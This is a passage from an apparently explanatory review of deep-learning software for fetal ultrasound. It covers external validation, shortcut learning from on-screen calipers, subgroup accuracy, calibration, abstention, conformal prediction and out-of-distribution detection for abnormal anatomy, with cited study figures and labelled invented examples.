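Suppose 1 fetus in 500 has a hole at a particular place in the heart wall, and a certain blurred appearance is ten times as likely when the hole is present. The chance of a hole given that appearance is still only about 2%, so a model that draws the most probable clean picture will draw an intact wall, even though the blur should have made the sonographer more suspicious. The model could also turn a gap caused by the angle of the beam into a convincing hole. In either case, the sonographer can no longer see that the original image was unreliable.

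The painting experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that after software removes an organ from an image, another model can still classify the image as containing it. A fair test of an enhancement method would use images of both healthy fetuses and fetuses with confirmed defects. Experts would judge the original and enhanced versions without knowing the diagnosis, and the researchers would count the defects that disappeared and the false ones that appeared. Until a method has passed such a test, it is safer to grade and archive the original frame and show any enhanced version beside it.

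## Testing on other machines, hospitals and patients

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from test images that closely resemble the training images and were often taken on the same machines by the same staff. A hospital that buys the software may have different machines, scanning habits and mix of patients. Domain shift is any such difference between the training images and the images the software is used on. Researchers measure its effect through external validation, which means testing the software on images from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training.

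### Building the test set

Measured accuracy rises when frames from the same woman appear in both the training set and the test set. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 women contribute ten near-identical frames each, with right outflow views from half of the women and three-vessel views from the other half. A network recognises the anatomy in 80% of the women. For the rest, it copies the label of the most similar-looking training frame. The developers train it on 800 frames and test it on the other 200.

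| | Split by frame | Split by woman |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the test set | About 90, nearly all also in training | 20, none in training |
| Correct where it recognises the anatomy | 160 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Correct where it copies a label | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 90% |

When developers split the data into training and test sets by frame, each test frame has about seven near copies in the training set. Copying the label of the most similar training frame is then almost always right, but it is right only half the time when the data are split by woman, because the most similar frame comes from someone else. Splitting by frame also gives the network a higher score for repeating the annotators' mistakes, since a wrong label on one of a woman's ten frames is probably on all of them.

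Splitting data by patient number may not stop the same fetus from appearing in both the training and test sets. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, found one fetus recorded under two numbers among only 32 handheld scans.

Near-identical frames also make a result look more precise than it is. For a measured accuracy *p* and *n* independent observations, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

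margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 200 independent frames and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If the network gets either all of a woman's frames right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size is the number of women, 20, and the margin is about 13 points.

The test set also needs whole scans, because saved stills leave out frames that almost show the standard plane. *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC* (2026) analyses a competition on videos from women in labour, recorded on three types of machine. The data contained 4,822 standard frames and 3,843 others, so a program that labelled every frame standard would be 56% accurate. None of the competing methods exceeded 80% accuracy. Most errors were false positives, frames that only resembled the standard plane. These planes differ from those in the anomaly scan, but a sonographer's video of that scan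 contains the same kind of lookalikes.

Test sets should include poor images and incomplete scans. Saphier and Saphier (2026), in *Retrospective Analysis of AI Alarm Rate in Prenatal Cardiac Screening*, measured how often BrightHeart's heart software raised an alarm about a normal fetus. They started with 3,925 scans by one physician, but the software analysed only the 1,858 that had at least two seconds of video for each of three heart views. A scan could fail this requirement because the heart was hard to see or because nobody had stored a clip. The alarm rate therefore describes only the more complete 47% of scans and may differ in the rest.

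Studies can avoid choosing easy cases by including every eligible woman in the order she arrives. *Fetal biometry and amniotic fluid volume assessment end-to-end automation using Deep Learning* did this with video clips from 172 women at four Moroccan centres. The software's measurements differed from the practitioners' by less than expert sonographers typically differ from one another. The training data included 172,293 Moroccan images, so the result is good evidence about new patients in Morocco but not about patients in other countries.

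### Shortcuts from marks on the screen

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the anatomy of interest. Saved ultrasound images contain many, because sonographers type the name of the view on the picture, draw an ellipse around a head or an abdomen, and place crosses at the ends of a femur. A network can learn to identify the plane from these marks, but they are absent during the live scan, when the software has to recognise the plane before anyone takes measurements.

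Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, measured how much a plane classifier relied on text and calipers in the images. They trained a network to sort third-trimester images into head, abdomen, femur and "other", using 2,830 images that all had text or calipers. They then tested it on 423 marked and 391 unmarked images from the same national database, and on 9,056 unmarked images from the Barcelona collection. No woman appeared in more than one set. They repeated the experiment with six methods of removing the marks, and the table shows three of these methods.

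| Training images | Marked test images | Unmarked test images | Barcelona images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks left in | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Marks covered with black boxes | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Marks filled in from surrounding pixels | 96.1% | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| Marks removed by a neural network | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.4% |

The network trained on marked images made errors on 3.0% of marked test images and 14.4% of unmarked ones. Part of this gap comes from image quality, because sonographers put calipers on their best images. Heads scored 2.9 out of 10 on average in the unmarked images, compared with 3.8 in the marked ones. Cleaning the marks from the training images recovered about 8 of the 11 lost percentage points, which is a better estimate of the effect of the network's reliance on the marks. Covering the marks with black boxes helped less, perhaps because the boxes' position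 and shape still showed where the marks had been.

Cleaning the marks off images made no difference on the Barcelona set. Nearly half of the Barcelona images belonged to the "other" class, compared with a tenth of the marked test images, and some were second-trimester scans, which the training set lacked. When Mikolaj and colleagues replaced about a quarter of the training images with unmarked ones, accuracy on the Barcelona set rose from 80.5% to 84.7% without any cleaning. The more varied training set seems to have helped with the new hospital.

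A later experiment avoids the problem of image quality by using the same picture throughout. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) took 110 recordings in which a sonographer froze the image and then added text and calipers, and compared a model's outlines of organs before and after the additions. They used the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 100%.

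The anatomy on the screen did not change, so the score should have been 100%, but it was 89% for the head and 82% for the cervix. Retraining the model on cleaned images raised these scores to 98% and 97%. Any hospital could repeat this test with a few recordings, without expert labels.

Software that removes marks from the images can also fail on other machines. Mikolaj and colleagues found the marks by their yellow colour, which would not work on a machine that draws them in green. Even on a single model of machine, software updates altered the resolution and appearance of the calipers during Venturini and colleagues' study.

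Text outside the picture is also a problem. *Multi-Center Study on Deep Learning-Assisted Detection and Classification* (2025), which examined brain anomalies, cropped details about the mother and the source of the image from its original images. If most of the affected fetuses came from one specialist hospital, a network could learn to associate that hospital's name or screen layout with anomalies. Cropping removes the name but not the texture each machine gives its images, so each hospital in the training set should contribute both normal and abnormal cases.

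### Plane classifiers in other countries

In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the Barcelona stills and tested it on images from Denmark and five African countries. The Danish images came from 1,008 women and the African ones from 25 women in each country. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random image of a given plane gets a higher score for that plane than a random image of something else (50% if the classifier guesses).

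With more than 500 training images, the average AUC in Denmark was above 95%. The results in Africa were lower and less consistent, except in Algeria, where the AUC reached 97.9%. The Algerian centres used a GE Voluson S8, a scanner also used in Barcelona, and followed a protocol similar to the one there.

The researchers then retrained the last four layers of the network on images from up to 12 women in each African country and tested it on images from the other women. They compared it with a network that had not been trained on the Barcelona images.

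| Country | Machine | AUC, local images only | AUC, Barcelona model retrained locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | GE Voluson S8 | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| Egypt | GE Voluson P8 | 90.8% | 98.8% |
| Malawi | Mindray DC-N2 | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| Ghana | Edan DUS 60 | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Uganda | Siemens Acuson X600 | 99.5% | 100% |

Retraining on images from four to six local women was enough to reach the highest AUC. That is very little data, but the test was easier than a real scan. The African sets contained only good examples of three or four planes, with one image of each per woman, and the researchers had excluded images with visible artefacts. There was no local "other" class, so they filled it with images from Spain during retraining. The network could therefore have learned that an image from the local machine is never "other". The African images could not have revealed this error, which would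 make the network label background frames as standard planes in a live scan. Even on these images, average recall after retraining was 0.92, so the classifier still missed about one in 12.

In 2026, Barrientos and colleagues tested the seven pretrained models from their Barcelona benchmark on the same African images, this time without local retraining.

| Model | Fully retrained: Barcelona F1 | Fully retrained: African F1 | Frozen: Barcelona F1 | Frozen: African F1 |
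|---|---|---|---|---|
| USFM | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| MOFO | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| FetalCLIP | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| UltraSAM | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| DINOv3 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The fully retrained USFM and ResNet50 were almost tied in Barcelona but five points apart on the African images. The Barcelona results alone would have given a developer little reason to choose the model that did better on the African images.

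Frozen FetalCLIP did better on the African images than on the Barcelona ones, probably because the task was easier. The African set has four classes instead of six, and the researchers suppressed the model's scores for the two missing classes, so it didn't have to make the difficult distinction between a femur and another long bone.

Ambsdorf and colleagues pretrained UltraDINO in Denmark and evaluated it on data from Spain, Brazil and China, but before each test they trained its final layers, or the whole model, on images from the same collection. The good results show that the pretraining was useful abroad, but not how the finished software would perform in a hospital that had supplied no images. The researchers themselves call for more data from low-resource settings.

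### Measurements on other machines

Measurement can fail more dramatically than recognition, because the software has to find exact points on the image. Di Vece, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A multicentre benchmark dataset for comprehensive landmark-based fetal ultrasound biometry*, assembled 4,513 images from 1,904 women at four sites, taken on seven types of machine. They trained a model to mark the two ends of each measurement and calculated its error relative to the true length:

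error = (*e*₁ + *e*₂) / 2*L*

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the distances by which the model misplaced the two ends, and *L* is the true length. On a 30 mm femur, an error of 0.03 means the model misplaced the ends by 0.9 mm on average.

| Training images | Test images | Head width | Abdomen width | Femur length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | Barcelona | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Barcelona | London | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
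| London | London | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| London | Barcelona | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| All sites | Barcelona | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| All sites | London | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The Barcelona model misplaced the ends of the London femurs by an average of 90% of the bone's length, so it effectively failed to find the femur. Yet the London model worked fairly well in Barcelona, so an external test in one direction is a poor guide to performance in the other. Experienced sonographers had selected all of these images as standard planes, so poor planes cannot explain the failure.

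Training on all the sites together removed it. But the combined model had trained on other images from London, so its good result there shows the benefit of including a hospital in the training set. The researchers would have to leave each site out of training in turn, and test on that site, to estimate how the model would do at a fifth hospital.

Gao and colleagues tested a larger change in equipment, from hospital machines to a handheld probe costing $1,350. Their model measured head circumference with an average error of 2.34 mm on images from the Dutch hospital that supplied its training data. On handheld images of 18 fetuses at a clinic in Georgia, USA, its measurements differed by 16.12 mm from those made on a hospital machine the same day. Several separate causes contributed to this gap.

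The first problem was the shape of the picture. The handheld probe produces tall frames, while the network takes wide ones. Stretching the frames to fit squashed the head by a factor of about 2.3 in one direction and raised the error to 49.45 mm. The researchers reduced the error to 16.12 mm by keeping the proportions, roughly locating the head and then cropping around it for a second measurement. Resizing mattered more in this study than anything else they tried, but few studies report how they do it.

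The reference measurement also contributed to the disagreement, because the hospital figure came from a different image of the same head. The model was off by 10.48 mm when compared with a person's tracing of the handheld image itself. In ten cases, the sonographer had also placed an ellipse on the handheld frame, and the model's result was smaller every time, by 8.12 mm on average. That corresponds to about 2.6 mm in diameter, which a different convention for placing calipers on the skull could produce. Adding a constant correction reduced the disagreement to 3.49 mm.

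Retraining on local images did not help here, although it had worked well for plane recognition in Africa. Using two local images made the model worse. Using 16 gave the best result and reduced the error by 1.37 mm, which could easily be chance with so few patients. The figure for the Dutch images may also be better than it should be. Gao and colleagues describe dividing the images, not the women, into training and validation sets, and the collection has more than two images per woman, so images of the same woman may be in both sets.

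### Working out which difference is responsible

In the African study, each country used a different machine, so comparing countries cannot separate the effect of the population from that of the equipment. Separating them would require testing the same model of machine in two countries, or two machines on the same women.

Statistical adjustment can help when there is enough data. Elgebaly, Fournel and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Disentangling of Temporal and Acquisition Bias in Fetal Ultrasound*, examined software that estimates fetal weight, using 31,386 sets of head, abdomen and femur images from 17 hospitals. At first, the errors seemed to depend strongly on how many millimetres each pixel covered, which varies with the zoom. But sonographers zoom out as the fetus grows, and the "true" weight was an estimate worked back from the birth weight, so it was less reliable for scans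 taken longer before birth.

Adjusting for the time to birth and other factors removed most of the effect of pixel size. A standard weight formula, which uses only the sonographer's measurements, showed the same pattern, so the neural network's training cannot explain the errors that both make.

| Shift | How it shows in the results | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| New machine | Accuracy drops on one manufacturer's images | Leave each machine out of training in turn, then test on it |
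| Software update | Accuracy changes after a certain date | Rerun a fixed set of scans before and after |
| On-screen marks | Output changes on a frozen frame | Compare the same frame with and without marks |
| Different frame shape | Heads look squashed, with large errors in size | Compare ways of resizing the image |
| Different measuring convention | Nearly all errors go the same way | Have a person measure the same frame |
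| Stills to live video | Many false positives between real views | Run every frame of complete scans |
| Earlier or later in pregnancy | Errors rise at the edges of the training range | Report accuracy by week |
| Different patients | More missed or unanalysed views in one group | Recruit enough women per group and count failed scans |

### Accuracy by patient group

The widest published test of plane recognition is a conference abstract, *Performance of AI for Automatic Detection and Localization of Fetal Ultrasound Views and Structures* (Morisset, Amabile and colleagues, 2026). It comes from Sonio, a French company that makes software for checking fetal scans, and four of its five authors work there. The test used 34,001 existing images from 69 centres in the United States, Europe and Africa, and 18 expert sonographers provided the correct labels. The software's sensitivity was 89.6% for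 20 first-trimester planes and 90.6% for 41 planes from later in pregnancy.

The researchers also analysed the results by machine manufacturer, region, the mother's age, stage of pregnancy, BMI, and race or ethnicity. They report "robust performance" in every group but give no figures for any of them. An overall sensitivity of 90% could combine 93% in four-fifths of the images with 80% in the other fifth, and a hospital where many women have obesity would need to know whether sensitivity was lower for them.

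The quoted margins of error, at most 0.6 percentage points, are about as narrow as they would be if all 34,001 images were independent. Several images usually come from the same examination, so the true margins are probably wider. Because the team collected existing images, the abstract can't show how well the software works on views that sonographers tried and failed to obtain.

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) give a fuller breakdown for another Sonio product, which flags abnormal findings. They tested it on 750 images from 287 examinations. Sonio staff also took part in this study.

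| Group | Images |
|---|---|
| BMI under 18.5 | 14 |
| BMI 18.5 to 24.9 | 236 |
| BMI 25 to 29.9 | 174 |
| BMI 30 or more | 259 |
| White | 150 |
| Black or African American | 43 |
| Asian | 24 |
| Race unknown | 533 |
| Made on GE machines | 375 |
| Made on Philips machines | 161 |
| Made on Samsung machines | 144 |
| Made on Canon machines | 70 |

The manufacturer groups and most of the BMI groups are large enough to reveal a big difference, but the Asian and underweight groups are too small. A third of all the images showed an abnormality, and at that rate about eight of the 24 images from Asian women would show one. If the software flagged seven of those eight, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. A study needs roughly 200 independent cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and for anomaly detection all of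 them must be affected fetuses.

Small groups also weaken claims that software works equally well for all patients. *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence* reports no significant differences by BMI or ethnicity, but describes the subgroups as small. With so few women, even a sizeable difference might not reach statistical significance.

The best evidence on BMI comes from the fetal weight study by Elgebaly and colleagues. The software's average error, 6.7% of the fetus's weight, rose by about 0.1 percentage points for every six points of BMI, after adjustment for other factors. This small increase is reassuring, but the analysis included only examinations with all three planes. It left out women whose images the sonographer could not obtain, who are more likely to have a high BMI. A test of live plane recognition would have to count those failures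 too.

Researchers exclude some groups altogether. The London trial described in *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence* included 78 women and used one model of machine. It excluded anyone under 18, anyone carrying more than one fetus and anyone who knew too little English to give informed consent. Saphier and Saphier also studied only single pregnancies. Twins are particularly difficult for a plane checklist because the software could tick off a four-chamber view of one fetus and a femur of the other. None of the studies here gives separate results for twins, women under 18 or women with a BMI above 40.

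Public image collections cannot fill these gaps, because most of them do not record who the patients were. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) gives this as the main reason why research on fairness in medical AI has largely ignored ultrasound. Hospitals that link images to patient records can fill some of the gaps. The Danish data in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) include 2,452 images from women with a BMI of 18 or less, compared with 14 in the underweight group of the Sonio study. Danish data are less useful for studying ethnicity, since Elgebaly and colleagues describe their cohort as ethnically homogeneous.

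## Detecting when the model is unsure or the anatomy is unfamiliar

Even a classifier with good average accuracy at a new hospital will mislabel some frames, and the sonographer needs to know which ones. Software can help if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, or if it can recognise out-of-distribution inputs (images unlike anything in its training data), but an ordinary plane classifier does neither reliably.

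### Why softmax scores are poor confidences

It is tempting to read the largest of the shares that softmax produces as a confidence. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class 94%:

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94

Each class's share depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give the top class a share of 94%, although they indicate little evidence for any of the three classes. An unfamiliar structure can therefore get a high share for one class just because it resembles the others even less.

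Training also contributes to overconfidence. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the others grows, even when the network already classifies the image correctly. Networks therefore tend to learn large gaps between scores, which produce probabilities close to 100% on new images, including some that they mislabel.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the scores in the example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the first class gets 74%. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled images held back from training. Scaling never changes the predicted label, because the highest score stays the highest. A temperature chosen on healthy fetuses at one hospital may be wrong for other patients or machines.

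### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the frames it labels with 80% confidence have the correct label. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the frames into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of frames in each bin:

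expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of frames in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. The figures below, for 1,000 frames, are invented.

| Confidence | Frames | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55 (55%) | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 140 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 630 (90%) | 7 points |

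The expected calibration error is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.4 percentage points. Lower is better, but a low error does not guarantee that confidence helps identify mistakes. This model is right 82.5% of the time, so it would have zero calibration error if it gave every frame a confidence of 82.5%, even though right and wrong frames would then be indistinguishable by confidence. Background frames also dominate the average over a whole scan, so the overall error can be small even when labels for the outflow views are badly overconfident.

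### Abstaining below a threshold

Abstention means the software gives no label when its confidence is too low. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the invented model above would label 700 frames and get 90% of them right. It would withhold 105 of its 175 wrong labels, but also 195 correct ones. The other 70 wrong labels would still reach the sonographer, with an average confidence of about 97%.

Arnaout, Curran and colleagues (2021), in *An ensemble of neural networks provides expert-level prenatal detection*, tested a threshold of this kind on 125 American screening scans containing 329,405 images. Across all the images, their classifier found good examples of five standard heart views with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 78%. When the researchers dropped the quarter of images with the lowest softmax shares, sensitivity rose to 96% and specificity to 92%. Softmax shares are evidently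 useful for ranking images even if their values are unreliable.

The better figures cover only the images that remained, so a view that the threshold removed entirely would not count as a miss. In live video, dropping a doubtful frame does little harm if a clearer one follows. But for a woman whose images are all poor, the same threshold could leave most of the checklist empty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a general study of abstention, warns that poor confidence estimates cause a model to abstain unnecessarily and to answer when the risk of error is high.

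### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The software averages the percentages they assign to each view and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If three networks give the four-chamber view 95%, 60% and 25%, the average is 60%, and the wide spread signals uncertainty that a single network's output might not show. The "ensemble" in the title of Arnaout and colleagues' paper is a chain of networks that do different jobs, not a deep ensemble.

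Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of answers from one network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, which discourages it from relying too heavily on a few features. The Monte Carlo version keeps dropout on during use, runs each frame through the network several times and measures how much the answers vary.

Both methods add computing time. SonoNet took 8 milliseconds per frame on a graphics card of its day, and video at 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds for each frame. Five such networks run one after another would take all 40, and 20 dropout passes would take 160. Faster hardware shortens these times.

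Neither method reliably detects an error that all the networks share. If every training image of the abdomen contains a stomach, five networks may all learn to rely on the stomach to recognize the plane. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, a study of retinal photographs, explains that a classifier's uncertainty depends on the task it learned and may be low even for images very different from its training data.

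*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* is the most direct comparison on fetal planes. It covers eight methods, including plain softmax, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and a light ensemble made of one network with several output layers. The researchers trained 160 networks on Danish images, some to recognise four planes and others to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's BMI group.

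With almost every method, the scanner networks were best at detecting that an image came from Barcelona or Africa. The plane networks were best at detecting other anatomy in images from their own source. But when the researchers used each network's uncertainty to decide when the plane classifier should abstain, the plane networks generally gave better accuracy on the remaining images. This makes sense because an image from a new machine can look unusual and still show an obvious femur. A hospital may therefore need one measure to detect that its images have changed and another to decide which labels to check. The paper gives its scores only in charts and concludes that no single method suits every purpose.

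Researchers have also applied these ideas to fetal measurement. *Confident Head Circumference Measurement from Ultrasound with Real-time Feedback for Sonographers* (2019) used Monte Carlo dropout to show sonographers how reliable an automatic head measurement was. In *Uncertainty Modeling in Ultrasound Image Segmentation for Precise Fetal Biometric Measurements* (2024), a model trained to outline heads tended to have high uncertainty on images of femurs. A femur looks very different from a head, so this is a much easier test than a head with a missing midline structure would be.

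### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) describes a common version that works with any classifier. For a plane classifier and a target of 90%, the steps would be:

1. Run the classifier on, say, 999 labelled images that it did not train on.
2. For each image, subtract the share of the correct class from 1. A large result means that the classifier gave the right answer little support.
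3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take the 900th. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For each new frame, list every class with a share of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%.

If the model assigns a frame probabilities of 70.5% for the four-chamber view, 26.0% for the left outflow view and 3.5% for background, the frame would get a set containing the first two labels. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a higher coverage target gives more certainty only by making the sets larger.

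The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of the sets contain the correct label if the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. It can meet this guarantee and still fail completely on a small group. If 1% of frames come from abnormal fetuses and none of their sets contains the correct label, coverage of 90.9% on the other frames still gives 90% overall.

No published study appears to have tested conformal prediction on fetal plane recognition. An example from elsewhere in obstetrics shows why coverage alone is a poor measure. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used recordings of the uterus's electrical activity to predict preterm birth. Coverage was close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the prediction sets contained both possible outcomes. Such a set can't be wrong, so all the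 errors were among the 27.3% of cases with a definite answer. At 90% coverage, about 37% of those definite answers would be wrong.

### When the landmark is missing

The standard planes are defined in terms of normal anatomy. The head measurement plane must include the cavum septi pellucidi, and the abdominal plane must include the stomach. But the cavum is absent in some brain malformations, and the stomach is in the chest in some diaphragmatic hernias. A classifier trained on healthy fetuses could respond to such cases in three ways, each with a different risk.

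The model could reject the frame. The sonographer would see that the plane was still missing and would probably keep trying, which would give them more time to notice the problem. But they might book a repeat scan when they should refer the woman.

The software could be biased toward more normal-looking frames. Suppose the four-chamber view is on screen for 100 frames and a hole in the heart wall is visible in 30 of them. If the software saved three frames at random, the chance that all three missed the hole would be about 34%. If it gave higher scores to frames in which the wall looked intact, all three could come from the other 70. The archive would then show a normal-looking heart, and a later reviewer would have no sign of the hole that the sonographer could have seen.

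The model could also label the abnormal frame confidently. For plane recognition this is the best outcome, because the sonographer gets the right view and can judge the anatomy. It becomes dangerous if the sonographer takes the tick on the checklist as a sign that the anatomy is normal. The model may even label the missing landmark as present, as one did when the stomach was painted over in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

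These outcomes are inferences, since no published study appears to have measured how often each one occurs in malformed fetuses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *AnomExpert* that software often cannot find standard planes reliably when the anatomy is abnormal. They therefore designed a diagnostic model that needs no plane labels, but they did not test that claim.

Arnaout and colleagues tested abstention on 125 scans, about 30% of which showed a heart defect. The sensitivity of 90% combines normal and abnormal hearts, so it doesn't show how the model performs on abnormal hearts alone. They also tested the classifier on 423 heart scans from a Boston hospital. Although 92% of these were from fetuses with heart defects, they reported its accuracy at recognising views only for the normal hearts, which would be about 34 scans. In the screening scans, the recommended views were more often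 present when the heart was normal, so software that needs these views will have fewer of them in affected fetuses.

There is some evidence that plane classifiers accept malformed brains. In *Unsupervised Detection of Fetal Brain Anomalies using Denoising Diffusion Models*, Olsen, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier on 43,297 Danish images from pregnancies with malformations of the brain or spine. It picked out 3,557 brain images from 492 patients. The researchers did not count the brain images it rejected, so the most distorted brains may be missing from their data.

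The clearest measurement comes from adults. *Accuracy of Deep Learning Echocardiographic View Classification* (Wegner, Benesch Vidal and colleagues, 2022) tested a network on 262 people with congenital or structural heart disease and 62 with normal hearts, all at one German hospital. The network had been trained on general heart patients.

| | Normal hearts | Diseased hearts |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 views | 66.7% | 48.3% |
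| Four-chamber view from the tip of the heart | 77.5% | 52.7% |
| Long-axis view from beside the breastbone | 98.4% | 76.5% |

A second network, trained on diseased hearts from the same hospital, reached 76.1% on other patients with heart disease. Part of that improvement may come from learning the hospital's machines and habits. Such differences between hospitals are less likely to explain the gap between normal and diseased hearts in the table, because both groups came from the same hospital. Adult hearts and views differ from fetal ones, so the gap may not be the same size in fetuses, but a similar drop in accuracy would most affect the pregnancies that screening is meant to find.

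A network's output may also give no indication that it is wrong. In *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, an ordinary network shown eye diseases absent from its training data assigned high probabilities to wrong diagnoses. A network redesigned to express uncertainty flagged 82% to 87% of images of unfamiliar diseases and at least 96% of images that were not retinal photographs. Software may therefore be better at detecting the wrong type of image than an unfamiliar disease in the right type.

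Researchers could test this directly with complete recordings of fetuses with confirmed anomalies and of healthy fetuses at the same stage of pregnancy. For each plane, they would record how often the software found it, its confidence score, and whether the saved frames showed the defect.

### Detecting unfamiliar images in fetal scans

Out-of-distribution detection usually starts with a model of familiar images and measures how poorly a new image fits it. In *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Mishra, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on 5,000 frames of five heart views from a collection of 359 scan videos, with no examples of other anatomy.

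The software compresses a frame into a smaller set of numbers, adds random noise and removes the noise in 100 steps. It guides the reconstruction with features of the original frame and the heart view that a separate classifier assigns to it. A heart frame should come out looking much the same, while a head should come out looking like a heart. The software flags the frame if the features of the original and the reconstruction differ too much.

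On 4,309 heart frames and 3,162 frames of heads, abdomens and femurs, the model had an AUC of 77.6%, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method, and an overall accuracy of 78.0%. The published figures imply that it caught about 75% of the non-heart frames and wrongly rejected about 20% of the heart frames. Guidance from the frame's own features accounted for most of the performance, since adding the heart view raised the AUC by only 0.2 points. The model is too inaccurate to filter a live scan, and it was not tested on telling normal hearts from malformed ones.

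*Learning normal appearance for fetal anomaly screening* (2020) trained a model only on normal hearts and tested it on hypoplastic left heart. The model's AUC was 81%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in the pediatric echocardiography laboratory*. Subtler defects would probably be harder to detect.

Saha, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging*, extended the idea to video. They trained a separate network on healthy heart videos from each of three English hospitals, then merged the networks' weights so that the hospitals did not have to share videos. The software compares each new clip with known examples and flags the whole video if any clip looks abnormal. The counts below are derived from the published percentages for 29 videos from an Australian hospital that supplied no training data.

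| Training data | Abnormal hearts flagged | Healthy hearts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| John Radcliffe, Oxford | 0 of 8 | 0 of 21 |
| St George's, London | 7 of 8 | 9 of 21 |
| Royal Brompton, London | 7 of 8 | 20 of 21 |
| All three, videos pooled | 0 of 8 | 0 of 21 |
| All three, networks merged | 6 of 8 | 1 of 21 |

The merged network did much better than the others, but with eight abnormal hearts its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. In the other rows, networks of the same design ranged from flagging nothing to flagging almost everything on a new hospital's videos. What they flagged as abnormal depended heavily on where they had trained, so a threshold set at one hospital may not carry over to another.

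For the brain, Olsen and colleagues trained a model on 13,568 images of normal fetuses. It adds noise to a new image, reconstructs a normal-looking brain and measures the difference. They compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on 250 normal and 250 abnormal images.

| Condition | Cases | AUC, trained on normal brains only | AUC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent corpus callosum | 38 | 76% | 63% |
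| Enlarged ventricles | 69 | 74% | 71% |
| Hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain) | 64 | 62% | 69% |
| Spina bifida | 39 | 57% | 78% |
| All abnormal cases | 242 | 62% | 67% |

An AUC of 62% is not far above guessing. The best result is for an absent corpus callosum. The cavum is often missing in these cases too, so this approach may be useful for brains that don't fit the definition of the standard plane. The overall result may understate how well the method works, because nobody checked that the anomaly was visible in each image.

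### Heatmaps and other explanations

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Saliency maps, which SonoNet uses to locate structures, highlight individual pixels. Grad-CAM, another common method, highlights a region because it uses the coarser feature maps in the network's later layers.

Heatmaps can reveal gross faults, such as a classifier that relies on calipers. Arnaout and colleagues used both methods and concluded that their view classifier relied on clinically relevant features. But if a classifier confuses the right outflow view with the three-vessel view, its heatmaps may highlight the same vessels in both cases. They show which parts of the image influenced the classification, but not whether it was correct. Heatmaps are also poorly suited to detecting a missing structure, since there may be nothing in the image to highlight.

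Maps of reconstruction error, like those of Olsen and colleagues, can mark features that differ from normal. They were useful for localised problems such as cysts, but less useful for an abnormally small head, which affects the whole image.

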